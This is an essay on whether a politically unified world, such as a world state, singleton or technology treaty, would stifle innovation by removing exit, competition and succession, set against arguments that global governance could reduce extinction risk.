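# Would a Politically Unified World Lose the Exit Option That Protected Innovation?

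## The exit option and the forms a unified world could take

The fragmentation thesis in economic history is the claim that division into many competing states protects innovation, because no single authority can suppress it everywhere. Historians use it mainly to explain why sustained economic growth began in Europe, which no ruler reunited after the fall of Rome, and not in China, which repeatedly reunified. In *Escape from Rome*, Walter Scheidel (2020) even suggests that Rome's collapse may have been the best thing ever to happen to humanity. Applied to the future, the thesis raises the question of what would protect a new idea from people who wanted to stop it if the whole world came under one government, one dominant power or one set of technology rules.

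The worry about having nowhere to flee is older than modern economics. Edward Gibbon, in *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire*, the third chapter of his *Decline and Fall* (1776), wrote that once the empire belonged to one man the world became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". A Roman who had offended the emperor was surrounded by an expanse of land and sea that he could not hope to cross undetected. Beyond it, Gibbon wrote, were only ocean, desert, hostile tribes, and dependent kings who would gladly hand back a fugitive in return for the emperor's protection. In the divided Europe of Gibbon's own day, the same man would have crossed a nearby border and found refuge, a new fortune and the freedom to complain. Gibbon was writing about political liberty and did not mention inventors in this passage.

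David Hume had already made a similar argument about learning in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742). He held that nothing favours learning more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy". Rivalry between the states was the obvious reason, but Hume put more weight on how small territories limit power and authority. Everyone in a small state hears of an act of oppression, whereas the ruler of a large one can oppress a distant province while the rest take no notice. By authority he meant the influence of an admired teacher's reputation on what other people think. The French were enthusiastic about Descartes, but foreign critics soon found the weak places in his philosophy, and Newton's severest examiners were also foreigners. In China, which Hume described as "one vast empire" with one language and one law, he thought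 the authority of Confucius had spread everywhere and nobody had the courage to resist it. He considered this one natural reason why the sciences had advanced so slowly there.

### How division protects innovation

Modern versions of the thesis run together three mechanisms, which are worth separating because a unified world might lose one and keep another.

The exit option is the possibility for people, capital or ideas blocked in one jurisdiction to continue in another that is independent of it. A Cato Institute review quotes Scheidel's remark that Europe's competing states "offered exit options to minorities, dissidents, and material and human capital". Ideas can also leave without their author. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in a VoxEU column drawn from his book *A Culture of Growth* (2016), gives the example of Galileo, whose banned books were smuggled out of Italy and published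 in Protestant cities, the *Dialogo* in Strasbourg in 1635 and the *Discorsi* in Leiden in 1638. Galileo himself stayed in Italy. In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005), Mokyr argues that the ability of original thinkers to move about the continent was the main thing that kept any single ruler from controlling them. It helped a great deal that scholars everywhere read Latin and wrote to one another. Publishing abroad is of little use without readers there, which is presumably why Hume wanted his independent states "connected".

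Competition between states, unlike exit, doesn't require anyone to cross a border. A ruler who would rather suppress an invention tolerates it, or even pays for it, because a rival might adopt it first. Mokyr quotes Immanuel Kant's 1784 observation that no state could slacken in its internal civilisation without losing power and influence to the others. In *Creative Forces*, a 1993 essay in Reason magazine, Mokyr traces this fear from Peter the Great's reforms to what he calls the "Sputnik effect", the surge of American research after the Soviet Union launched its satellite in 1957. The Cold War nearly isolates the effect of competition from that of exit, because few Soviet engineers could emigrate and the rivalry still drove research.

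The Ming dynasty's long-distance voyages of the early fifteenth century are the opposite case. In *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of Scheidel's book, Mark Koyama (2021) reports that the Chinese court launched them at enormous expense and dropped them as soon as its preferences changed, while competition gave European states a continuing reason to send ships. Peter Turchin's *The Great Escape* (2020) describes a harsher form of this competition. States that could not hold together under it disappeared, as Poland-Lithuania did when its neighbours partitioned it in the eighteenth century. Others survived by copying their rivals' cannon and drill.

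Succession can work without refugees or frightened rulers, as long as some other society is still open to new techniques when the current leader stops accepting them. Mokyr compares the history of technology to a relay race in which each society carries the torch for a while and then hands it on, as seventeenth-century Holland and early nineteenth-century Britain did. He expects every leader to become less innovative eventually, a generalisation he named Cardwell's Law. Having many states protects innovation only if their institutions are independent of each other, because otherwise they could all turn against it together.

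Historians dispute how much of Europe's rise political division explains. Koyama, who finds the thesis fairly persuasive, concedes that nobody yet knows "how much it mattered". Mokyr himself points out that India, the Middle East and Africa were also divided for long periods without a comparable take-off. Rival explanations include English coal and access to the Americas. Mokyr also lists warfare, protectionism and failures of coordination among the drawbacks of division, and Scheidel says it caused a lot of suffering inside and outside Europe.

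### From a world state to similar rules

"A unified world" can mean anything from a planetary government to a hundred parliaments that happen to have passed similar laws. The most unified familiar form is a world state, a single government with a legitimate monopoly of force over the whole world. Karim Jebari and Julia Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, take a definition of this kind from the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who thinks such a state is inevitable. Arguably none has ever existed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* notes; Rome and imperial China were "the world" only to the people inside them. Under a world state, an inventor whom the authorities stop in Lagos cannot continue in Lima, because the same authorities govern both. A federal world state might let its provinces keep different laws, and people could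 then move between them, but only for as long as the central government allowed it, whereas the exit option requires an independent destination.

A world state is one kind of singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not be a government. A superintelligent machine could qualify if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. So could a moral code that told its followers to favour one another, if enough people adopted it, cheating was easy to detect, and staying outside brought too many disadvantages. These forms can be ranked by strength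 only roughly, since a machine with total surveillance could control the world far more tightly than a democratic world republic.

By Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, and those colonies would give people somewhere to go. When an ordinary state stagnates, he adds, its people can emigrate, rivals can overtake it, foreign techniques can spread into it, and the example of a more flourishing country can inspire reform. None of this would happen in a badly run singleton, although a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself.

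A world system of governance is a looser idea. Jebari and Adler define it by its effects: global institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A centralised world state would meet this description, but so would a voluntary union of sovereign states. Daniel Deudney, one of the theorists they discuss, wants a version in which no single centre holds the weapons and several separate authorities must agree to any use of them. Under this arrangement, countries could keep their own laws on most things, and the exit option would survive. Military competition would not, since the system's purpose is to end it. Mokyr credits fear of that competition with opening conservative courts to new techniques. Commercial rivalry would presumably continue.

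A treaty on one technology is narrower still. It may ban the technology or impose a moratorium, with or without a date or condition for ending it. If every state capable of the work joins and complies, researchers in that field cannot move their work elsewhere, while those in other fields are as free as before. A single capable state outside the treaty restores the exit option. The treaty also weakens competition in the field, provided that governments believe their rivals are complying.

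Finally, separate states can come to have similar rules, whether or not any authority requires it. This process is called regulatory convergence, and it needs no treaty. Hume saw something close to it in the medieval Church, which he called "one large state within itself". Christendom had many rulers, yet its schools admitted only Aristotle's philosophy. The example is imperfect, because the Church had a head and a chain of command, but it shows that political division doesn't guarantee diversity of opinion. In 1993 Mokyr warned of a milder version, in which French and German laws were growing more alike and diversity and competition would shrink as a result. Under convergence, unlike under a binding treaty, any government can change its mind without asking the others, and it may profit by being first. Bostrom would count convergence as a singleton if it went so deep that everyone came to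 share fundamentally the same values or goals, which is far more than having similar rules on reactors or cloning.

Nobody has lived under a singleton, so the first two rows of this table are deductions from the definitions.

| Form of unity | Exit | Competition | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| World state | Removed; movement between provinces depends on the centre | Removed | Removed, unless the centre tolerates independent-minded regions |
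| Other singletons | Removed | Removed | Removed, unless the singleton preserves internal variety |
| World system of governance without a world state | Kept | Military rivalry removed, commercial rivalry kept | Kept while national institutions stay independent |
| Treaty on one technology | Removed for that technology if all capable states join | Weakened for that technology | Removed for that technology, kept elsewhere |
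| Convergence without a treaty | Narrowed for as long as the rules match | Kept, since any state may break ranks | Weakened if all states turn against innovation together |

### What "stagnation" can mean

People who warn that a unified world would stagnate may have very different outcomes in mind. The mildest is that work on one technology stops while everything else continues. A broader outcome is slower general growth, in which inventions still arrive in every field but at a lower rate. Hume made this kind of charge against China, writing that progress there was slow but never that it had stopped. In a long general halt, nearly all fields stop for centuries and later recover. Permanent stagnation is a worldwide halt from which civilisation never recovers, although humanity survives. Some philosophers count it as an existential catastrophe.

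The literature does not keep these distinct. In his Reason essay, Mokyr predicts that under a central global government, however benevolent, economic progress "would sooner or later come to an end". He plainly means a general halt, but he does not say whether it would last three centuries or for ever, which makes an enormous difference to anyone deciding how much to fear a world state.

Most of the historical evidence concerns the milder outcomes, and it is easy to generalize too far from it. Turchin cites the historian Kenneth Chase, who found that the Chinese developed gunpowder weapons feverishly while the country was divided and that the work came to a standstill under unified regimes. If Chase is right, this is decent evidence that unity can halt a technology. But peace removes the main reason for wanting better weapons, so the standstill is only weak evidence about technologies such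 as looms or medicine.

Permanent stagnation would require a halt that spread to every field, covered the world, and never ended. The halt in Chinese gunnery met none of these conditions. European gunsmiths continued their work, and development resumed in China during the next period of division. But that recovery came when the empire broke up, and a world state that never broke up would offer no such opening. The Chinese record therefore cannot settle whether a world state's stagnation would be permanent.

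## The case that a unified world would stop innovating

Joel Mokyr was not arguing against open borders in his 1993 essay for Reason. Trade and travel make countries richer, he wrote, and a peaceful world government might be very prosperous for a while. What worried him was the merging of laws and institutions. Once the last customs officer has gone home and everyone can work wherever the pay is best, integration has little more to give. Further growth has to come from new technology, the one source of growth that Mokyr thought would never run into diminishing returns. His reasons for expecting technology to stall go like this:

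1. Every technologically successful society breeds groups that want to block new techniques, and sooner or later they win.
2. Progress has continued in the world as a whole only because another society took over whenever the leader closed.
3. A world with a single set of laws and institutions has no other society in it.
4. Progress therefore ends when that single society closes.

Even a benevolent government would not escape the pressure against innovation, since it comes from citizens defending what they already have. In 1993, Mokyr blamed environmentalists, liability lawyers and trade unions for this pressure in America.

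The argument also assumes that a society that has closed will not reopen by itself, though Mokyr did not state this. If closed societies often reopen on their own, innovation in a world state would pause for long periods but not stop permanently.

### Why people block useful inventions

In *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1997), Mokyr argues that resistance to new machines is usually rational rather than ignorant or superstitious. A skilled worker has spent years learning a trade, and finds it harder to learn another as he ages. If a machine makes his skill worthless, he loses income for the rest of his life, even if his children will manage fine. Owners of machinery have less reason to fight because they can buy the new kind, as the Lancashire mill owners did when steam replaced water power. The people who gain from an invention could in theory compensate the losers and still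 come out ahead, but direct compensation is rare because somebody would have to identify the losers and measure what they had lost.

Losers get little help from the market, which has no way to register a "no". A weaver who hates factory cloth can refuse to buy it, but he can't stop his neighbours from buying it. So he turns to his guild, the courts or parliament. Mokyr writes a society's decision about a new technique as a weighted mixture:

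G = αM + βD + (1 − α − β)V

M is the market's verdict, D is the verdict of some authorised body (a parliament, an expert panel, a court, a dictator, even a mob), and V is a popular vote. One can read each weight as the share of cases that M, D or V settles. Opponents of an invention try to lower α and then win over whoever decides the remaining cases. In a divided world each country sets its own weights, but under a single legal order a lobby that lowers α lowers it for everybody.

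The European craft guilds show how far established producers can go to block innovation. Many guilds began as honest arrangements for training and mutual insurance. Over time they fixed prices, so an inventor could not undersell his competitors. They also prescribed how to make each product and limited who could enter the trade. As late as 1772, the printers' guild of Basel used the law to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

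*Technological Inertia in Economic History* (Mokyr 1992) points out that the losers from an invention also tend to be better organised than the winners. An invention may ruin one trade in one town while saving every consumer a few pennies, and only the trade will organise in response. Organised resistance doesn't always succeed. British handloom weavers rioted against the power loom in the 1820s and failed to slow it down, whereas farm labourers who rioted against threshing machines at about the same time had some success.

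The same paper gives good examples of innovations that met resistance in one society and succeeded in another. Around the time of the French Revolution, French armourers resisted Honoré Blanc's attempts to make muskets from interchangeable parts. The method later flourished in the United States, where it became known as the American System. Barthélemy Thimonnier's sewing machine met similar hostility in France half a century later, and sewing machines also found their market in the United States. If French guildsmen could have lobbied a government that also ruled America, both might well have taken much longer to spread.

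Some resistance to new technology is worthwhile. Mokyr's 1992 list of technologies whose costs probably exceeded their benefits includes asbestos and leaded petrol, and in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996) he allows that opposition can be a socially useful source of stability. A world government that blocked a few inventions would therefore not necessarily stagnate, but nobody can tell in advance which inventions will do more harm than good.

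### Is Cardwell's Law a law?

The historian Donald Cardwell, as quoted by the website Human Progress, wrote that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period". This is hard to test because "historically short" doesn't specify a length of time. If a country is still inventive after two hundred years, a defender of the claim can say that two hundred years is still historically short.

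Mokyr's own example in 1993 was the United States. He wrote that many people thought it was about to succumb to Cardwell's Law, and that it was gradually conceding industries such as cars and consumer electronics to other nations. American companies went on to dominate the internet and much of the software industry. One mistaken example doesn't refute a general tendency, but it suggests that even Mokyr, who named the law, could not reliably recognise its signs.

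Some of the historical pattern would also appear if societies never turned against innovation. Suppose ten countries are equally capable and luck decides which one leads in each century. Each leader then has only a one in ten chance of leading in the next century too. A historian would see one leading innovator after another lose its lead, and would be tempted to explain each case by complacency or vested interests.

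A country can also lose the lead and keep innovating. Britain had fallen behind by the early twentieth century, yet the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) that growth in Britain and Sweden has averaged around 1.5% a year over the past two centuries, which compounds to roughly a twentyfold increase. Mokyr thinks resistance played an important role in Britain's decline, but says in the 1992 paper that it would be an exaggeration to call it the most important cause. He also credits free trade with keeping British reactionaries weak. This limits what the growth figures can show, because Cardwell's Law is about societies left on their own. Industrial Britain was never on its own, since it could import foreign machines and engineers, including Marconi and Siemens.

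The few societies that came close to being on their own were pre-industrial, and Mokyr's main examples are Rome and late imperial China. In *The past and the future of innovation* (2018), Mokyr describes the world economy as stationary for about 97% of recorded history, so stagnation was common. But vested interests are only one possible reason. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, attributes the end of earlier growth spurts to war, epidemics and natural disasters. If he is right, a world government might even help, since it would prevent at least some wars.

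The economic historian Eric L. Jones disagrees more fundamentally with Mokyr. Jones thinks growth is the natural condition of most economies and that politics and culture keep suppressing it. Mokyr jokes in his 1997 paper that some readers may find this like arguing over whether a zebra is black with white stripes, but the difference matters a great deal for a world state. On Jones's view, a closed world would start growing again whenever its rulers stopped obstructing growth, while on Mokyr's view, something would have to push it to grow.

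Mokyr's later writing is also more hopeful than his essay. In his VoxEU column, he wrote that scientific and technological progress, once under way, "may be irresistible", provided the market for ideas is competitive and open. He also observed that the world was hardly closer to unification than in 1600. His greater confidence was therefore about a divided world and doesn't amount to withdrawing his warning about a united one.

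Cardwell's Law is best treated as a loose pattern with a plausible mechanism. Mokyr's argument can still hold, because even a weak tendency for societies to close themselves to innovation would eventually affect a world with only one government. The important question is how much better a divided world would do.

### A worked example with ten states

Suppose that in any year an open state has a 1% chance of closing to innovation, and a closed state has a 0.5% chance of reopening. Open periods then last 100 years on average and closed periods 200 years, so each state spends two thirds of its time closed. Nobody has measured these rates, and they are used here only to illustrate the argument.

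A single world state would be closed 67% of the time. Ten independent states would all be closed at once only 1.7% of the time, or (2/3)¹⁰. These worldwide closures would also be short, lasting about 20 years on average, because the chance that at least one of the ten states reopens is about 5% a year.

Real states are not independent, because their governments see the same disasters and copy each other's laws. Suppose half of each state's closing risk comes from worldwide shocks that close every open state at once. Each state is still closed two thirds of the time, but all ten are now closed together about 10% of the time. If every closure came from a worldwide shock, that figure would rise to about 17%, still far below the 67% for a single state, because the states would still reopen separately. In this model, a divided world keeps most of its advantage when states close together but reopen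 separately, and loses all of it only if they also reopen together.

Adding Mokyr's unstated premise to the model means that a closed state can reopen only if at least one other state is open. A single world state then closes for good after 100 years on average. Ten independent states that all start open can also close for good, but this takes about 1,600 years on average. When only one state is still open, another usually reopens before that one closes, because the open state has a 1% chance of closing that year, while the chance that one of the nine others reopens is about 4.5%.

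Worldwide shocks do much more damage here, because the first one closes every state permanently. If they account for half of the closing risk, ten states last just under 200 years on average, only about twice as long as a single state.

| Assumptions | One world state | Ten states |
|---|---|---|
| Independent closing and reopening | Closed 67% of the time | All closed 1.7% of the time |
| Half of closing risk is worldwide | Closed 67% of the time | All closed about 10% of the time |
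| All closing risk is worldwide | Closed 67% of the time | All closed about 17% of the time |
| Reopening needs an open state; independent closing | Permanent closure after 100 years on average | Permanent closure after about 1,600 years on average |
| Reopening needs an open state; half of closing risk is worldwide | Permanent closure after 100 years on average | Permanent closure after just under 200 years on average |

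Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress*, built a more elaborate simulation along these lines, in which pressure groups use politics to try to suppress successful inventions and institutions adapt as the struggle goes on. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy inevitably fell into permanent stagnation. In a world of several competing economies, Cardwell's Law still held for each economy separately but no longer for the world as a whole. In the ten-state example, however, all the states will eventually be closed at once, because their number is finite and a closed state can reopen only with help from an open one. Both models depend on the assumption that a closed society needs outside help, and their results can't be evidence for that assumption because it is built into them.

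### Hanson on rules that decay

The economist Robin Hanson has a similar fear, but his argument doesn't rely on vested interests. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares several kinds of system that decay, including large computer programs. Programmers add features and patch the code for new hardware, usually in a hurry. Parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other, so each further change breaks more things and costs more. Tidying the code helps for a while, but companies almost always end up replacing large systems with new ones written from scratch.

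Hanson thinks legal systems age in much the same way, with occasional simplifications such as Justinian's reform of Roman law. He adds that older firms tend to grow more slowly and that empires rise and fall. But whole industries and ecosystems keep improving even as the firms and organisms in them die. He worries that global governance might be more like a single organism than an ecosystem, though he poses this as a question and doesn't claim to have answered it.

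The mechanism is plausible, and Mokyr describes a similar one in technology, where the more the parts of a system depend on each other, the harder it is to change any of them. But his 1997 paper also points out that engineers can often get round this with adapters, such as voltage converters or railway cars with adjustable axles. Lawmakers can similarly use exemptions, pilot schemes and sunset clauses. Even very old laws can be repealed. England banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth, in 1551, and Parliament repealed the ban in 1809, during a boom in textile machinery.

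Hanson's examples don't all support the same conclusion. He says the rate at which firms die doesn't seem to depend on their age, so old firms aren't much like organisms wearing out. Empires are the closest comparison to a world government, and decayed empires often collapse. In a 2023 addendum, Hanson cites a study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that pre-modern states became more vulnerable as they aged. A world government that decayed like this might eventually break up into independent states. The breakup could be terrible to live through, but the possibility of it is a reason to doubt that the stagnation would be permanent.

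Software is the more worrying comparison if the decayed system can't be discarded. A company can run the old program while a separate team writes the replacement. A world state replacing its legal code would have no foreign code to borrow, and would have to keep governing eight billion people under the old one in the meantime. Hanson tentatively suggests keeping global rules simple and modular. If he is right about the cause of the decay, a short treaty on one subject would decay more slowly than a world legal code.

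### Somin on voting with one's feet

In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin objects to world government mainly because people could no longer "vote with their feet". A single ballot almost never changes the result of an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. Someone deciding whether to emigrate has more reason to study the alternatives, because her choice determines which government she will live under. Governments that want to keep skilled workers and investment have to take these decisions into account.

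Somin's other argument is that separate countries make comparison possible. Governments learn from each other's successes, and their citizens notice when people in the next country live better. He believes that the example of the West helped to bring down communism in Eastern Europe. Comparison matters especially for technology, because people normally can't see what they lose when an invention is blocked. If one country bans a new crop while its neighbour grows it, farmers in the first country can see the harvest they are missing. Under a worldwide ban they would have no such comparison, and the officials who imposed it could go on believing that it did no harm.

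Somin concedes that a world government might give people more chances to move by abolishing immigration controls. But he doubts that the provinces of a federal world state would stay free to differ for long, since central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, especially in crises. These are fair examples, although all three countries remain federal and inventive.

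Somin also worries about dictatorship. He supposes that a democratic world government has a 1% chance each year of becoming authoritarian, which gives it a 63% chance of doing so within a century. Somin understates this risk as 37%, which is the chance that it stays democratic for the whole century (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The 1% is a guess, and a dictatorship would not necessarily be hostile to every technology. But a dictator with no foreign rivals would have less reason to tolerate inconvenient technologies, and Somin, following the economist Bryan Caplan, thinks such a regime could last longer than any before it.

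### Rival states or rival firms?

Most inventors work for companies or universities, and thousands of these could still compete with one another under a world government. This is probably the best objection to Mokyr's argument, and some of his own evidence supports it. In his paper on mobile scholars, Mokyr says that power in early modern Europe was as fragmented within states as between them. Universities, boroughs and guilds ran their own affairs, and local magistrates often ignored the capital. A thinker who lost one patron could look for another without necessarily crossing a border.

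For that paper, Mokyr collected the biographies of 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750. More than a third died outside the country or city-state of their birth. If Britain, Germany and Italy each count as one country, the share falls to about 17%. By the first measure, the share was 50% for those born between 1500 and 1550 and about a third for those born after 1700. Mokyr attributes the decline to rulers gradually giving up on suppression, partly because they knew their victims could leave, so fewer people had to leave. The numbers are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because people also moved to study or find work, and Mokyr admits that he could not separate the motives. Scholars who moved for a better salary could still do so under a world government.

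A strong central government can even protect inventors from local enemies without their having to emigrate. In the 1560s the armourers of Paris stopped three coppersmiths from making an improved helmet, until the king overruled them. In 1855 the cabinetmakers' guild of Vienna sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a new way of making bentwood furniture, for not being a registered cabinetmaker. The court dismissed the case after making his workshop an "Imperial privileged factory".

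But these rescues depended on the centre siding with the inventor. Rival firms produce many ideas and give investors several chances to back a good one, but they can't help an idea that the law forbids, because the same law binds them all. Mokyr argued that people who lose from an innovation bypass the market and appeal to those who make its rules. When they succeed, the inventor needs a place with different rules, which a rival firm can't provide.

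The internal divisions that protected early modern thinkers may not protect their successors either. Mokyr attributes part of the weakness of early modern governments to slow communication, which made it hard for a capital to control daily life in the provinces. He describes Europe's good fortune as a "coordination failure in the suppression of innovation". A world government with modern communications would find it much easier to coordinate that suppression. Its universities and provinces could still defy it only if they had money, courts and legal powers that the centre could not take away.

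## The case that lasting survival requires a unified world

The rivalry that made European rulers tolerate new techniques also gave them better weapons. Jebari and Adler argue that great powers who feel threatened do things that could end in human extinction, and they cite *Escape from Rome*, the same book in which Scheidel praises Europe's exit options. They defend the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which the risk of extinction is unusually high and will stay high for a few centuries, but will then fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives. Many writers on extinction seem to believe this without explaining why the risk should fall. Jebari and Adler think it will fall because a world system of governance will probably emerge and remove many of its causes.

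### How global institutions would lower the risk

Jebari and Adler think only a war between great powers is likely to involve enough nuclear weapons to threaten the whole species. Terrorism, insurgencies and even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan with their present arsenals would probably not pose that threat. Great wars can also spread disease, as the First World War spread influenza. Institutions that settled the great powers' disputes would make such wars less likely.

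This part of the argument is nearly true by definition, because Jebari and Adler count something as a world system of governance only if it significantly reduces the risk of war between states. It is harder to show that such a system could exist and would last. It might also fail from within, because if the provinces of a world state inherited nuclear weapons, a civil war between them could be as destructive as a war between countries.

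Great powers endanger everyone even when they are at peace. They back coups, finance insurgents and impose technological embargoes on each other. They also rush to develop dangerous weapons and neglect safety, as the Soviet Union did in its biological weapons programme. Jebari and Adler expect that ending military rivalry would reduce the pressure to put speed before safety, including in AI.

Better cooperation would help with dangers that nobody intends. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hoarded protective equipment and tests, withheld important data and in some cases spread disinformation about foreign vaccines. The same behaviour in a much deadlier pandemic could be disastrous. With greenhouse gases, each country is tempted to leave the expense of cutting emissions to others, and a global authority could tax or sanction those that did. Carl Sagan argued that without trusted global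 institutions, a system for deflecting asteroids would make extinction more likely, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. The world spent about $2.4 trillion on its armed forces in 2023, and a unified world could spend some of that on reducing other risks, though Jebari and Adler admit that nothing guarantees it would.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unity would help enough. As Jebari and Adler present his argument, a national government has reason to protect only its own citizens, so it undervalues anything that protects humanity as a whole. A world government would have reason to protect everyone. But the United States already has 4.2% of the world's people and China has 17%, so a world government's incentive to prevent extinction would be a little over twenty times as strong as the American government's and about six times as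 strong as the Chinese government's. Thorstad thinks this increase should not reassure anyone who believes the risk is high.

Jebari and Adler reply that unity would change the situation governments face as well as their incentives. Two governments can care deeply about survival and still build terrible weapons, because each fears being the only one without them. A world system of governance would remove the reason for this arms race. This is a good reply to the claim that unity works only by making leaders care more, but it doesn't show that the total effect is large. If rivalry and failed cooperation cause three quarters of extinction risk, removing them completely would cut the risk by a factor of four. To cut it by a factor of more than twenty, rivalry and failed cooperation would have to cause over 95% of the risk. Jebari and Adler give no figure, and they concede that the size of the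 reduction is hard to predict.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Small groups probably can't end civilisation with the weapons that exist now. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would happen if a future invention changed that. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

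His main illustration begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He imagines instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. Physics students would soon have worked it out, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

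The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world is now:

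- States can't watch their citizens closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

A world like this could be vulnerable in ways other than easily made bombs. A technology might give powerful states a strong reason to attack. If missile submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect, whichever superpower struck first in the Cold War might have escaped retaliation, and each would have feared that the other was about to try. Billions of people might also each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as they would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. Or an experiment might destroy the world by accident, even if everyone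 had coordinated well and thought it safe. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that scientists made their mistake there rather than in the earlier calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

Making people less destructive would not help much against the easy bomb. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of potential mass murderers might cut the risk from such inventions by only 5% or 10%, since some inventions might be so powerful that one murderer would be enough. He therefore turns to preventive policing through a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers intervene when software detects suspicious activity. If this cost $140 per person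 per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP.

Domestic policing can't stop states from attacking each other, so he thinks they would also need a global authority able to ban the dangerous weapon and inspect for it. The same authority might have to make every state police its own population. If one person with a home laboratory could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger all the others.

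Bostrom's argument conflicts most directly with the fragmentation thesis on this point. In the ten-state example, an invention was safe as long as one state stayed open to it. By the same arithmetic, a dangerous invention is very hard to stop. If each of ten states has an independent 90% chance of preventing some line of research, the chance that all ten prevent it is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Bostrom compares a country that refuses to monitor its citizens, perhaps because it values their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. The Inquisition might have made a similar complaint about Leiden, where Galileo's *Discorsi* was published.

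Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes only that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, though other reasons might outweigh it, and he doesn't recommend building the Panopticon.

### Liberal objections

Surveillance on this scale would let a government suppress much more than doomsday weapons. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion and allow an intolerant majority to impose its views on everyone. People who know they are always on the record might also become "blandly conventional". That would hurt innovation even without any bans, because new ideas often look foolish or disreputable at first. Julian Sanchez, whom Bostrom quotes, warns that an architecture of surveillance "would be difficult to dismantle" and would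 give too much control to anyone who later wanted to misuse it.

A government with the power to prevent a catastrophe also may not use it for that purpose. States have killed millions of their own citizens. Bostrom notes that a ruler with automated police and robot workers would have less to fear from revolt or economic collapse, two threats that help restrain such killing today.

Good vaccines, masks and air filters could also make an engineered virus survivable without anyone watching the people who might release it. Bostrom favours work of this kind, but he thinks it covers only some of the possible black balls. Much of the disagreement is over whether some technology will always make defence far harder than attack. Nobody knows, and past inventions are weak evidence because a civilisation that had drawn a black ball would probably no longer exist.

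Bostrom's answer to the fear of tyranny is partly that governments could build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. If a blogger published a recipe for mass murder tomorrow, they might have only hours or days to respond, far too little time to build one. They could require several independent parties to consent before anyone looked at the data. Building the system carefully in calm times might even keep governments from building a crueller one in a panic. But the next government would inherit the standby system, and Bostrom admits that it could make oppression more likely.

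### Competition and a future nobody chose

Competition could also spoil the future without killing anyone. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He gives the historical example of farming, which feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering does. Farming societies therefore grew larger and tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and most people would probably have rejected the change in a vote, but nobody could have organised one.

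Future competition might change people's successors even more. Suppose minds running on computers come to do most of the world's work and can copy and modify themselves. Those that work hardest would spread, and traits that didn't help them compete would gradually disappear. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, one of the lost traits is consciousness, so the economy continues with nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom discussed such outcomes in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*. In his note on singletons, he says there is no firm reason to expect evolutionary pressures always to favor desirable outcomes, and that a singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed.

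Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Independent states could coordinate strongly enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors, as the Andaman islanders could before foreign ships reached them. If nothing else would work, the probability of an evolutionary future has a lower bound:

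P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who puts each of these at 50% must accept a probability of at least 12.5%, assuming humanity survives. Assadi does not defend any particular estimate. A world government might not help, because it could choose badly or break up. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

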